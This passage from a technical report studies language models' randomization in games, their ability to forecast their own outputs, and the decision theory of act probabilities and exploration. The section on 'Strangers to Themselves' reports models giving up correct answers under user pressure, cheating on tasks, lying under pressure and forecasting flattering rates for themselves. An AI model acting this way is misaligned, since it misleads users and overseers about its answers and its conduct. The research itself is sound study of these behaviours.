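Foster then had each model make ten choices in a row while seeing its earlier ones. With even odds, five of the six models chose each option close to half the time overall, but only by switching options 80 to 99 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a fair coin. Gemma 4 chose each option exactly five times in all 48 of its sequences, whereas a fair coin would do so in about 12. Anyone who had seen the first nine choices in one of Gemma's sequences could therefore predict the tenth with certainty.

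Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 filled quotas in the same way when the odds were uneven. When told to choose an option with a probability of one third, Gemma chose it exactly three times in 44 of 48 ten-choice sequences. Independent draws would do this in about 12. The other four models chose the more likely option almost every time.

Foster next gave the models a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1, and left them to decide how to use it. The models called it for nearly every decision. The table gives their average error in percentage points. Even a perfect randomizer would show some error, because the number of choices is limited.

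| Model | Error without the tool | Error with the tool | Expected error of a perfect randomizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

### Choosing the odds in a game

In the second task, the models had to work out the odds themselves in an uneven version of Matching Pennies. One player, Row, chooses Top or Bottom, and the other, Column, chooses Left or Right. Row wants to match Top with Left or Bottom with Right, and Column wants to avoid a match. In the version with a \$10 base prize, Row earns \$20, \$40 or \$80 for Top and Left, \$20 for Bottom and Right, and \$10 for failing to match. Column earns \$20 for avoiding a match and \$10 otherwise.

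Row should choose Top half the time, even when the prize for it is \$80. As in the earlier example with unequal prizes, each player's equilibrium odds are the ones that leave the other indifferent, so Row's odds stay the same because Column's prizes never change. Column should choose Left with a probability of one half when Row's top prize is \$20, a quarter when it is \$40 and an eighth when it is \$80.

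Without the tool, all six models favored the action that could win the large prize when they played as Row. When the top prize was eight times the base prize, they chose Top between 95 and 99.7 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for people who played this version in an earlier experiment. Many of the models had calculated the right odds first. Foster read a sample of replies, including 16 from Gemma 4. In all 16, the model worked out the equilibrium and then argued for a single action. In one, it noted that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, then wrote "But since I have to pick one" and chose Top.

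Correct overall frequencies can hide a failure to choose at random. Gemma 4 chose whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies. Foster listed Top first in half of the prompts, so when the game was symmetric, Gemma 4 chose Top in half of its replies as Row, which is the correct frequency.

The random number tool helped less in the game than in the first task, because some models didn't use it when the prize was large. Gemma 4 used it in 98 percent of its decisions in the symmetric game but in only 7 percent when Row's top prize was larger. Foster estimated how much an opponent could gain by learning each model's pattern of choices. Against Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. Against the other four, an opponent could earn about 4 to 14 percent more than in equilibrium, even though the tool was always available to those models.

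## How well do language models forecast their own outputs?

When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78 percent of requests. Someone who has seen a few dozen replies can predict the next one fairly well, but that doesn't show that the model could have predicted it. A model's forecast of its own output can fail because its self-model has the odds wrong, or because the sampler draws a different output even though the odds are right. Only the first is a lack of self-knowledge, so we need to measure it separately.

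### The best score a forecast can get

A forecaster that knows the odds and has to name one answer should name the most likely one. It will then be right as often as that answer comes up, so its best possible accuracy is 10 percent when ten answers are equally likely and 97 percent when one answer has a probability of 97 percent.

A model that simulates itself perfectly can still fall short of this limit. Suppose it forecasts by sampling one answer from its own output probabilities. The forecast then matches the real answer with probability Σ *pᵢ*², where *pᵢ* is the probability of answer *i*. For GPT-4o's random numbers this is between 61 and 66 percent, whereas always forecasting 42 would be right 78 percent of the time.

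If the forecaster gives odds instead of a single answer, we can charge it log₂(1/*q*) bits whenever an answer occurs to which it gave probability *q*. For real odds *pᵢ* and forecast odds *qᵢ*, the average charge is

Σ *pᵢ* log₂(1/*qᵢ*) = *H* + Σ *pᵢ* log₂(*pᵢ*/*qᵢ*).

*H* is the entropy of the model's answers, and no forecaster can get below it. The remaining term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the forecast odds are exactly right and positive otherwise, so it measures the error in the self-model.

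The table applies this to a model that picks a number from 1 to 10. In the lower two rows, it picks 7 with 97 percent probability and the other numbers with equal probability to one another.

| Real odds | Forecast odds | Accuracy of the best guess | Average charge (bits) | Entropy (bits) | Excess (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% each | 10% each | 10% | 3.32 | 3.32 | 0 |
| 10% each | 91% for 7, 1% for each other | 10% | 5.99 | 3.32 | 2.67 |
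| 97% for 7 | the real odds | 97% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 97% for 7 | 19% for 7, 9% for each other | 97% | 2.43 | 0.29 | 2.14 |

Accuracy alone doesn't measure how well a model forecasts its own output probabilities. A model may forecast those probabilities perfectly and still predict only 10 percent of its outputs correctly. Predicting 97 percent correctly may take little more than identifying its most likely answer.

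### Predicting oneself and predicting another model

*LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, by Binder, Chua and colleagues, describes a 2024 experiment that most later studies respond to. The researchers asked a model to predict a property of the answer it would give to a question, such as the answer's third letter. If the model would continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" with Honduras, the correct forecast is "n." The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

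Language models were bad at predicting their own outputs without special training. GPT-3.5 predicted its own answers less accurately than Llama 3 70B predicted GPT-3.5's. So Binder and colleagues trained each model on examples of its own behavior, trained a second model on the same examples, and tested how well both predicted the first model's answers to new kinds of question. Every model predicted itself better than the other models predicted it. Llama 3 70B predicted its own answers 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted them, although GPT-4o is generally the stronger model. Binder and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access, meaning knowledge of themselves that an outsider with the same behavioral data lacks.

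One experiment tested how well models forecast the distribution of their answers at temperature 1. A model trained on its own behavior was better calibrated than one trained on another model's behavior.

In a further experiment, researchers took a model that had learned to predict itself and trained it on another model's answers, which also changed its behavior in other situations. Its forecasts shifted to match its new behavior without any new training in forecasting. If the model had relied on a memorized record of its old behavior, its forecasts would have become outdated.

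The advantage disappeared on harder tasks. Models could not predict properties of long outputs such as stories, and learning to forecast themselves didn't help them on related tasks such as coordinating with copies of themselves.

Some readers objected that the training might only teach a model to ignore the hypothetical. The model would treat "what would be the third letter of your response?" as "what is the third letter of the next country?", work out the country and give its third letter. Binder and colleagues accept that something like this may be happening, and call it self-simulation. For this report, whether the forecast is correct matters more than whether the process counts as introspection.

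Self-simulation would also explain why the stories were harder to forecast. The regress described earlier doesn't arise, because the run the model is forecasting only answers a question and contains no forecast of its own. But a model that can't write down its reasoning has to make its forecast in roughly one pass through its layers. It can simulate a short answer in that pass, but not a story of several hundred tokens, because writing the story takes a new pass for every token.

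### Do similar models predict each other just as well?

Llama and GPT-4o differ in training data and design, which alone may explain why GPT-4o predicted Llama poorly. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for such differences by using 21 open models, some of which differ only in their random starting weights.

Their method compares two measurements. For a pair of sentences that differ in one detail, such as a grammatical and an ungrammatical version, the direct measurement is

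log *P*(sentence 1) − log *P*(sentence 2),

calculated from the probabilities the network gives each sentence. The other measurement comes from asking the model which sentence is better English and reading the probabilities of its two possible replies. A second experiment did the same for next words, by comparing the probabilities a model gives two continuations with its answer when asked which continues the text better. A model with privileged access should give answers that match its own probabilities more closely than they match those of a near twin.

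The more alike two language models were, the better one's answers about sentences predicted the probabilities the other assigned to them. Models had no advantage in predicting their own probabilities beyond what this similarity explained. They understood the questions, since they usually picked the right sentence whether judged by their answers or by their probabilities. But the two methods agreed only weakly about which sentences a given model would get right or wrong. A model seems to use different knowledge to answer questions about a sentence than to produce sentences.

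Song and colleagues gave their models no training in self-prediction, which Binder's models had needed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to judge claims about their own behavior and about each other's. Training helped considerably, but each model judged the other as well as the other judged itself. Both are much smaller than GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B. Neither negative result therefore comes from large models trained in self-prediction, as Binder's were, and the original finding may still hold for such models.

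*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) provides evidence on the other side, though it tested explanations instead of direct forecasts. A model explained one of its answers, and a different model used the explanation to predict what the first model would do in other cases. The first model's own explanations helped more than those from other models that had seen the same inputs and outputs, even when the other models were stronger. Some models may have had this advantage because they could consult their written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason before answering, had it too. The experiment did not match models for similarity as closely as Song and colleagues did, so similarity might explain part of that advantage.

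Comparisons between models can also miss a model's privileged knowledge of itself. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) examines forecasts of whether a model will answer a question correctly. Models tend to get the same questions wrong, so another model can forecast well by judging how hard a question is, which makes any advantage from self-knowledge hard to detect. The best test cases are ones where models behave differently, and forecasts about a specific model are also most useful there.

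### Can a model tell its own temperature?

Temperature is hard for a network to report because it is a setting of the sampler, and the network receives only the resulting tokens. In 2025, Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan asked Gemini models to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge from it whether their temperature was high or low. A model appeared to judge correctly, and Comşa and Shanahan counted this as a modest form of introspection because the temperature had caused the report.

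In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue that this definition is too generous. A person who wakes up and is shown a thermometer reading taken while they slept can say whether they have a fever, but they haven't introspected. Song and colleagues propose that introspection must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with no more computation.

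Song and colleagues repeated the test with four GPT and Gemini models at temperatures from 0 to 2, but varied the wording of the request. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting was. The researchers then asked all four models to classify sentences as written at a low temperature (at most 0.5) or a high one (at least 1.5). The models did no better than chance, and were no more accurate on their own sentences than on another model's.

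In principle, a model could estimate its sampling temperature better than an outsider who has only the text, because it computed the probability of every token it wrote. The sampler picks unlikely tokens more often at high temperatures, so a model could infer the temperature by tracking how unlikely its tokens were, but these four models showed no sign of doing so.

### Forecasting a word, or the end of a line of reasoning

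In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) gave models a writing prompt and asked them to predict one particular word of their reply, such as the third, without reasoning first. This is a more exact task than predicting a property of the answer, and a forecast counted only if it matched the word exactly. The main text mentions positions up to the tenth word, but the appendix lists only the first three.

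Accuracy ranged from 38 percent for Hermes 4 405B to 60 percent for Llama 3.3 70B. The models generated their replies at temperature zero, so each prompt had only one possible reply, apart from occasional rounding differences, and the best possible accuracy was close to 100 percent. Sampling noise therefore explains almost none of the errors. Even the 60 percent score is less impressive if many replies open with common words such as "The," which are easy to guess.

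Another task involves predicting the result of a much longer stretch of output. Naphade and colleagues wrote ethical dilemmas with two options and kept 196 on which three other models disagreed strongly. A model reasoned at length about each dilemma and gave a probability for each option, which the researchers averaged over ten runs. Separately, the model predicted, without reasoning, what it would conclude after reasoning. It also gave an immediate opinion as a baseline. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its eventual conclusions than its immediate opinions were, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

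Naphade and colleagues take their results as definite proof that models have access to their long-term behavior. A simpler explanation is that the words "after careful reasoning" in the prediction prompt make a model answer more carefully. The team's analysis of Qwen3-32B fits this explanation. The model spread its attention over more of the dilemma when asked for a prediction than when asked for an immediate opinion. Copying the prediction run's attention pattern into the immediate-opinion run reproduced 24 percent of the difference between the two answers.

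The cross-model comparison is better evidence. Across the whole benchmark, which also includes tasks such as recognizing which prompt led to a given text, models scored higher when tested on themselves than other models did when tested on them (*p* = 0.021). They did so without the self-prediction training that Binder's models had needed. But Naphade and colleagues didn't control for how similar the models were, so the objection from Song, Mahowald and Hu applies here too.

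A small experiment suggests that a model might gain such knowledge from being trained to produce the outputs. Naphade and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to begin its answer to each of 500 questions with a randomly assigned word. When they asked the model what its first word would be, it tended to name the right one, although the training had never included such predictions. The model may have learned only to connect each question with a word, which is enough to forecast how its answer will begin.

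### Does a model know its own habits?

Forecasting a single answer is different from forecasting how often a model does something. *Strangers to Themselves* used nine tests to measure habits such as giving up a correct answer when a user objects, cheating on a task and lying under pressure. It tested nine models from six labs, three of them both with and without reasoning. Each test has many conditions. In the test of giving in to users, each condition is a school or university subject, and a model's rate is how often it abandons a correct answer in that subject. A good self-forecast should identify the conditions where the rate is higher.

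The measured rates come from a limited number of replies, so even a perfect forecaster would not correlate perfectly with them. The researchers handle this noise in much the same way as the scoring limits above. They estimate *c*, the highest correlation a perfect forecaster could reach, and drop cases where the behavior is too noisy or too constant to rank.

They also estimate how much there is for a model to know about itself in particular. Let *r* be the correlation between a model's rates and the average rates of the other models. The part of its measurable variation that is specific to it is about

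1 − (*r*/*c*)².

If the other models' average correlates with a model's results at 0.6, and the highest achievable correlation is 0.8, the average leaves 44 percent of the predictable variation unexplained. In the study, this share ranged from about 4 percent for accuracy on exam questions, where the same subjects are hard for all the models, to about 97 percent on a test of whether agents follow company policy. A model that fails to describe itself therefore misses very little on the exam questions but nearly everything on the policy test.

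The forecasts were poor on both. The table shows the average correlation between the forecasts and a model's actual rates for questions containing different amounts of information.

| Who makes the forecast, and about whom | Information given | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about AI in general | a description of the situation | 0.16 |
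| The model, about itself | its own past rates in other conditions | 0.19 |
| Another model, about this one | the same past rates | 0.28 |
| The model, about itself | the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI in general | the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models, each about itself | the exact test questions | 0.35 |

Asking a model about "capable AI agents in general" predicted its behavior at least as well as asking it about itself. The average of other models' answers about themselves did better still. Averaging gives that forecast a slight advantage because individual errors partly cancel out, but the question about AI agents in general has no such advantage. Each model's answers also fit the other models' behavior (a correlation of 0.25) almost as well as its own (0.27).

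The larger models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, described themselves about as poorly as the small models, although the estimate is too rough to rule out a slight improvement.

Putting "you" in the question clearly made the answer more flattering. When they had only a description, models forecast rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI in general on tests where a high rate is harmful. Llama 3.3 70B forecast that it would never give in to a user, in any subject.

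The researchers also trained four models on records of their own behavior. The models learned to predict the habits in the training data, but the training changed those habits, so the forecasts partly described how the models behaved before training. Retraining on the new behavior would change it again. Similarly, in MacKay's breakfast example, reading a prediction changes the brain it describes. In both cases, the process could still settle on a forecast that stays true, but a single round of training doesn't guarantee this.

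These results are compatible with Binder's. That study suggests that when a model forecasts a single answer, the forward pass that would produce the answer already contains the information needed, and training can teach the model to report it. No single pass contains a rate across hundreds of situations, because that rate depends on what the network would do if someone ran it hundreds of times. The model therefore has to estimate its habits from other information, and much of what it has learned about AI assistants comes from text about AI assistants in general.

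### Reading the network's state

Even if a network contains the information for a forecast, the model may not be able to report it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* tested whether models can report their internal activity by changing that activity and asking about the change. Its author, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, recorded the pattern of activity produced by a concept, such as text in capital letters, then added that pattern while the model was processing an unrelated question. At the most favorable strength and position in the network, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the addition and named the concept in about 20 percent of trials, before writing anything they could have inferred it from.

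In one experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread," into Opus 4.1's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model called it an accident. But when he also added the pattern representing "bread" to the network's activity from before the word appeared, the model said it had intended the word and made up a reason for it. The model seems to compare what it wrote with a trace of what it was about to write. That trace would be a kind of forecast, but Lindsey stresses that these abilities are unreliable and usually fail.

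In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) question how much such experiments establish. A model might notice that something is odd without being able to tell whether its internal activity was changed or the prompt was odd. To test this, the researchers added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model toward a concept. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials too, even when told to distinguish an injection from an odd prompt. The researchers couldn't test the Claude models, because outsiders can't alter those models' internal activity.

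Researchers also reexamined experiments in which models had seemed to predict labels computed from their own internal activity. A simple classifier given only the unprocessed input words did as well as the models. When the researchers made the labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the most common label.

Singh and colleagues want evidence that a model represents its own states as states, and they argue that Binder's result doesn't provide it, even if the privileged access is real. Forecasting doesn't require such a representation, because a model could predict its next word by partly computing it, without representing itself.

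*A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) examines what models can learn to report about themselves if training rewards it. Proprioception is the sense that tells people where their limbs are. Geiping chose internal facts that a researcher can check exactly. One question is which "expert" in layer 17 ranked highest for a certain word. Experts are alternative blocks of a network, and many current networks send each token to only a few of them. Geiping also asks for the probability the model gave to the token that came next, or for the entropy of its forecast at that point in bits.

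Geiping's training method avoids a problem in *Strangers to Themselves*, where the correct answers changed as the model trained. The program doesn't store the answers but reads them from the network during the same pass on which it trains the model, so they always describe the current network. After training, the small open model LFM2.5-8B could answer most of these questions in ordinary conversation, including those about entropy. Where training had changed the right answer, the model mostly gave the new one. Models from three other families also learned to report which expert handled a token. LFM2.5-8B did not learn to say what share of the work the leading expert received.

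These reports concern tokens already in the conversation, so they aren't forecasts. But the model computes a token's probability before the sampler draws it. Geiping's result shows that a network can learn to report these probabilities, which a good self-forecast requires. Models that haven't been trained to do this don't seem to do it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favorable conditions but isn't reliable in general.

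### Can a model forecast its own random pick?

The obvious experiment would be to ask a model for the odds that it will pick each number, then ask it many times for a random number and compare those odds with its actual picks. No published study appears to have done this, though two lines of work come close.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, told 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10 without revealing it. They then asked whether it was a particular number, in 200 separate conversations for each of the ten numbers. If a model has settled on a number and answers honestly, its probabilities of answering "yes" to the ten questions must add up to 1, even if it favors some numbers.

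Eleven of the 17 models answered "no" almost every time, whatever number the question named, so their sums were below 0.05. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o came close to the correct total, at 1.09, but this was a coincidence. Its sum was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3, and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20. Models that answered "yes" mostly did so when the question named 7.

The models hadn't picked anything, because a choice is sampled only when the model writes it out. If a model says "I've thought of a number" without writing one, no number has been sampled, and its later answers are guesses at a plausible reply. A model with a private scratchpad could write the number there, but this works only if the scratchpad is still available when the next question arrives.

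*Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (2026) found the same thing in longer games with ChatGPT, which had to think of a five-digit number and tell the player how well each guess matched it. ChatGPT contradicted itself in every game. In one, its first six answers left only 73685 as a possibility, but it scored that guess as a partial match. At the end of four games it named a number, and each time the number conflicted with at least four of its answers.

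A model can't report its pick in advance because it hasn't made one yet, but it could still forecast the odds of each possible pick. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) tested this for ordinary questions in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*. They wanted a model to summarize all the answers it might give, as in "I'm 75% sure that it's Paris," followed by the other cities it might name. To score a summary, they took a new answer from the model, hid one word, and had a second model guess the word, once from the summary and once from 50 sampled answers. The closer the two sets of guesses, the better the summary captures the model's actual distribution of answers.

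Even strong reasoning models struggled to summarize the distribution of their own answers. But when the researchers showed a model samples of its answers, it could summarize them well, so it was able to describe a distribution but lacked knowledge of its own. Jang and colleagues' results suggest that the same would be true of random numbers, since GPT-4o could state the odds it was supposed to follow, but its choices did not match them.

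If GPT-4o's self-model assigned equal probability to every number from 1 to 100, its forecasts would have an average log loss of 6.6 bits per pick. The 200 answers that Jang and colleagues collected had an entropy of at most 1.6 bits. GPT-4o may sometimes pick numbers that didn't appear among them, but 42 made up 78 percent of the answers, and that share limits the entropy to 2.2 bits. At least 4.4 bits of the loss would therefore come from the self-model's error. Nobody has measured what probabilities GPT-4o actually assigns to its own picks.

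### How much of the failure is noise?

Language models forecast their own outputs poorly in the experiments on self-prediction. Naphade and colleagues had models forecast words with almost no sampling noise, yet the best model was still wrong 40 percent of the time. In *Strangers to Themselves*, models could see the exact test questions when they made their forecasts, which typically reached only 27 percent of the highest correlation that noise allowed. Kirchhof and colleagues asked models to summarize their output distribution, so an unlucky draw could not make a correct summary wrong, but the models still failed. All three failures come mainly from a poor self-model, and better training might reduce them.

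When a model picks a number at random, the amount of prediction error caused by noise depends on how evenly its picks are spread. Even a perfect self-model would mispredict GPT-4o's number 22 percent of the time and GPT-5.4's about 89 percent of the time, since GPT-5.4 gave its most common number in only 11 percent of replies. Training the network can't reduce this error unless it also makes the picks less random, because the network never receives the random number that determines each pick.

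Geiping found a similar limit inside the network. Sometimes two experts are nearly tied for a token, and a rounding difference determines which ranks first. The trained model could usually name one of the two, but when the top-ranked expert changed between runs, the model did no better than guessing at reporting which had ranked first.

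## Must an agent be uncertain about its own actions to choose well?

Garrabrant's agent assigns a probability to its own choice and then acts on it. Some philosophers argue that nobody can rationally do this while making up their mind. Wolfgang Spohn wrote in 1977 that probably anyone would find it absurd for people to have probabilities for things under their control. Isaac Levi gave the view its slogan, "deliberation crowds out prediction." On this view, a diner choosing between red and white wine can't rationally think there is a 70 percent chance that she will choose red, although a friend at the table can think this about her.

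Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), distinguishes a weak and a strong version of the thesis that deliberating limits what an agent can predict about its own choice. In the weak version, a deliberating agent can't give any of its options a probability of 0 or 1, while in the strong version it can't give them any probability at all. If the strong version is true, an agent that chooses by predicting itself is irrational from the start.

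### The dispute over act probabilities

Spohn's simplest argument is that an agent's probabilities for its own actions have no use. People choose the option they like best, however likely they were to choose it.

Spohn also argues that a person's willingness to bet on their own acts doesn't reveal how likely they think those acts are. The price a person considers fair for a bet on rain does reveal how likely they think rain is, like a share price in a logical inductor's market. But suppose a person prefers B to A and would switch to A only for a gain of more than \$4. A bet that costs \$10 and pays \$15 if they do A is worth taking, because they can then do A and gain \$5. A bet that costs \$4 and pays \$6 isn't, because the gain is only \$2. Both bets cost two thirds of the prize, so if the choice depended on the probability of A, the person would take both or neither.

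Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, uses a similar bet to argue that an agent that assigned probabilities to its own acts would have nothing to decide. Suppose an agent prefers *a* to *b*, and somebody offers it a bet that pays \$10 if it chooses *a*. It can pay any price up to \$10, since it can then choose *a* and get its money back. If its probability for *a* is the highest price it would accept divided by the prize, that probability is 100 percent. The agent is then certain that it won't choose *b*, so *b* is no longer a real option. But principles of rational choice are supposed to rule out some of an agent's options, and here the agent has only one.

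Levi's critics dispute the link between probability and betting. Rabinowicz replies that the agent may doubt whether it will choose *a* after buying the bet, in which case paying the full \$10 would be foolish. Similarly, a driver behind a slow car may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but unwilling to accelerate unless sure of swerving. Levi answers that the agent chooses the bet and the act together, so this doubt cannot arise. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Hájek rejects the link altogether. Hájek is confident of falling asleep tonight, but would be much less confident after accepting a bet that paid a million dollars for it, because the bet changes the probability it was supposed to measure.

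Hájek also finds a gap in Levi's argument that is especially relevant to computer programs. An agent can be certain that it will choose the best option without knowing which option is best. It deliberates to find out, and until it finishes, it can't rule out any option it hasn't yet judged. The pi program was uncertain about its own direction for the same reason.

Some defenders of the thesis also claim that deliberating agents have no evidence about what they will do. Hájek disagrees, following the philosopher James Joyce, who argued in 2002 that an agent's own intentions are evidence, and better evidence than any onlooker has. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) describes a case in which neuroscientists implant a chip that controls your thoughts and tell you they will send you for a walk at lunchtime. You can predict the walk without having decided to take it. A decision also gives you a view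 of your future, but that view rests on your reasons for acting, not on evidence of what is likely.

*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) connects the debate to an argument like the one about the contrary program. That argument shows that no yes-or-no forecast can be correct if the agent defies it, but a predictor can still assign probabilities, as Garrabrant's coin shows.

Levi says that deliberation crowds out prediction, but he accepts that a deliberating agent could assign probabilities to its own actions and considers them useless only for the decision. Rabinowicz thinks they can help with the decision, because an agent can save time by thinking less about options it is unlikely to choose. In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price think that Levi's thesis has a valid core but that some of the apparent disputes over it are about terminology.

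The betting arguments have little force against an agent that uses a logical inductor. The traders place the bets, and their winnings give the agent no reason to act differently. Hájek also points out that a well-known decision theory, Richard Jeffrey's, needs act probabilities. It rates an act *A* by how likely each state of the world *S* is if the agent does *A*:

*P*(*S* | *A*) = *P*(*S* and *A*) / *P*(*A*).

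This formula shows why the weak thesis still matters. If the agent is certain that it won't do *A*, then *P*(*A*) is zero and the formula gives 0/0, so the agent has no estimate of what *A* would lead to.

### An agent that always takes \$5

In the 5-and-10 problem, an agent can take \$5 or \$10 and wants as much money as possible. Suppose it is certain that it will take \$5. It can then believe anything about taking \$10, including that it would get nothing. If it believes that, it takes \$5 and never finds out that it was wrong.

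*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows that this can happen to an agent that uses a logical inductor. Each day, the agent looks up its expected payoffs for taking \$5 and for taking \$10, then takes the option with the higher one. One trader, which starts with most of the money in the market, bets that the agent would get nothing for taking \$10. These bets are void if the agent takes \$5.

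The trader can build such a bet from ordinary shares. Suppose it wants to hold down to 1 percent the probability of getting \$10 given that the agent takes \$10. It sells one share of "the agent takes \$10 and gets \$10" and buys 0.01 shares of "the agent takes \$10." At a conditional probability of 1 percent, the sale exactly pays for the purchase. If the agent takes \$5, both sentences are false and the trader breaks even. If the agent took \$10 and got it, the trader would owe \$1 and receive one cent.

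The agent never takes \$10, because the trader's bets make doing so look worthless. Other traders may know better, but they don't have enough money to move the price. The next day, the rich trader still has all its money and can do the same.

Garrabrant's example shows what the definition of a logical inductor allows, but not what a typical one would do. A simple fix in this case would be to require the market's prices to be consistent with whatever the agent has already proved, since it can prove that its payoff equals the amount it takes. This doesn't help when the agent can't prove what its options lead to and has to learn from experience.

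### Acting against a proof

Agents that choose by searching for proofs have a similar problem. In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. So if an agent choosing between \$5 and \$10 takes the \$5, the statement "if the agent takes \$10, it gets \$0" is true, and the agent might prove it. The proof would then lead the agent to take the \$5, which makes the statement true.

The standard remedy is the chicken rule. Before choosing, the agent checks whether it can prove that it won't take some action. If it can, it takes that action immediately. *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Nesov, 2012) calls this a diagonal step, because the agent contradicts a prediction as the contrary program does, though here the prediction would come from the agent's own proof search. If its logic is sound, the agent never finds such a proof, because finding one would make it take the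 action and so make the proven statement false. The rule therefore keeps the agent from proving what it will do, even though the agent never has to apply it.

Nesov explains how this blocks misleading proofs, using an argument we can apply to the 5-and-10 problem:

1. The agent can prove "if I take \$10, I get \$10" with a proof of length at most *L*.
2. Suppose it could also prove "if I take \$10, I get \$0" with a proof of length at most *L*.
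3. It can't get both amounts, so together these proofs show that it won't take \$10. The combined proof is only slightly longer than 2*L*.
4. If the chicken rule covers proofs of that length, the agent finds this one and takes \$10. The proof has then led to a false conclusion, which is impossible if the logic is sound.

So no misleading proof of length *L* or less exists. A reader objected that making the agent search through longer proofs changes its program, which might make the proof in step 1 longer too. Nesov agreed that it could.

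### Exploring by going against a forecast

The corresponding remedy for an agent that uses probabilities is epsilon-exploration. The agent picks a small number *ε*, such as 1 percent. If it assigns a probability below *ε* to taking some action, it takes that action. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff. This is the predict-and-reverse coin with a threshold of *ε*, so the randomness comes from the agent's inability to predict itself.

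If *ε* is 1 percent, the agent now takes \$10 about once every hundred days, on days that no trader can identify in advance, and the rich trader loses 99 cents per share each time. The trader eventually runs out of money, and the agent learns that \$10 is better. From then on, the agent takes \$5 only when it explores. Garrabrant's precise result is that the frequency of \$5 choices keeps returning to about *ε* or less, though it may be higher in between.

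Estimates about rare actions are still imprecise. *Musings on Exploration* points out that dividing by a small probability magnifies errors. If *P*(*A*) is 1 percent, an error of 0.1 percentage points in *P*(*S* and *A*) becomes an error of 10 percentage points in *P*(*S* | *A*).

A fixed *ε* also makes the agent keep taking bad actions forever, so it would be better to explore less over time. But if exploration falls too quickly, the rich trader survives. *Density Zero Exploration*, which describes an idea of Garrabrant's, gives the example of exploring with probability 2⁻ⁿ on day *n*. The expected number of explorations is then 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1, and a rich enough trader can survive that many losses.

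A slower schedule, such as 1/*n*, does not solve this, even though 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit. The trader can choose to bet only on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, where the expected number of explorations is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 2. The agent may then keep choosing badly on nearly all of those days. The same strategy defeats every exploration rate that shrinks to zero and that traders can compute quickly, because they can choose days far enough apart to keep the expected total finite.

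Density-zero exploration therefore guarantees enough exploration on every infinite set of days that an efficient program could pick out. We give each such set *X* a positive weight *p*(*X*), with the weights adding up to 1. If day *n* is the *k*th day in *X*, then *X* contributes *p*(*X*)/*k* to the probability of exploring that day. The total is

*εₙ* = Σ *p*(*X*)/*k*,

where the sum covers all the sets that contain day *n*, and *k* is the day's position in each set. For example, if the powers of two have a weight of 1/8, they contribute 1/88 on day 1,024, which is the eleventh power of two counting from 1. That is about 1.1 percent, compared with 0.1 percent under the 1/*n* schedule.

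The expected number of explorations on any set *X* is at least *p*(*X*)(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ...), which is infinite. Yet *εₙ* approaches zero, because each set contributes less as more of its days pass.

Traders can't compute *εₙ* quickly. If they could, they could pick out a set of days on which it was small enough for the total to be finite, but we have just seen that no such set exists. So the agent needs more computing time than the traders do. The program that defeated every fast bettor also had more computing time than its opponents, and it too worked from a weighted list.

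The method may still fail if traders learn the results slowly. Some trader has to keep the price of exploring accurate. According to *A Difficulty With Density Zero Exploration*, this trader's possible debt may keep growing while it waits for its bets to pay out. If it limits its bets, it may earn too little from exploration that keeps getting rarer. A later note on the post says this is correct but not very relevant, because quick feedback on some subset of the days is enough.

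Reducing exploration over time doesn't remove the danger, since the agent will still eventually try everything. *Musings on Exploration* lists some actions that nobody should try even once, such as launching a nuclear arsenal or flying downward when close to the ground. *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* reports more generally that if an environment is even slightly difficult and dangerous, exploring enough to guarantee strong long-run performance is enough to kill the agent.

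### What an unpredicted action can't reveal

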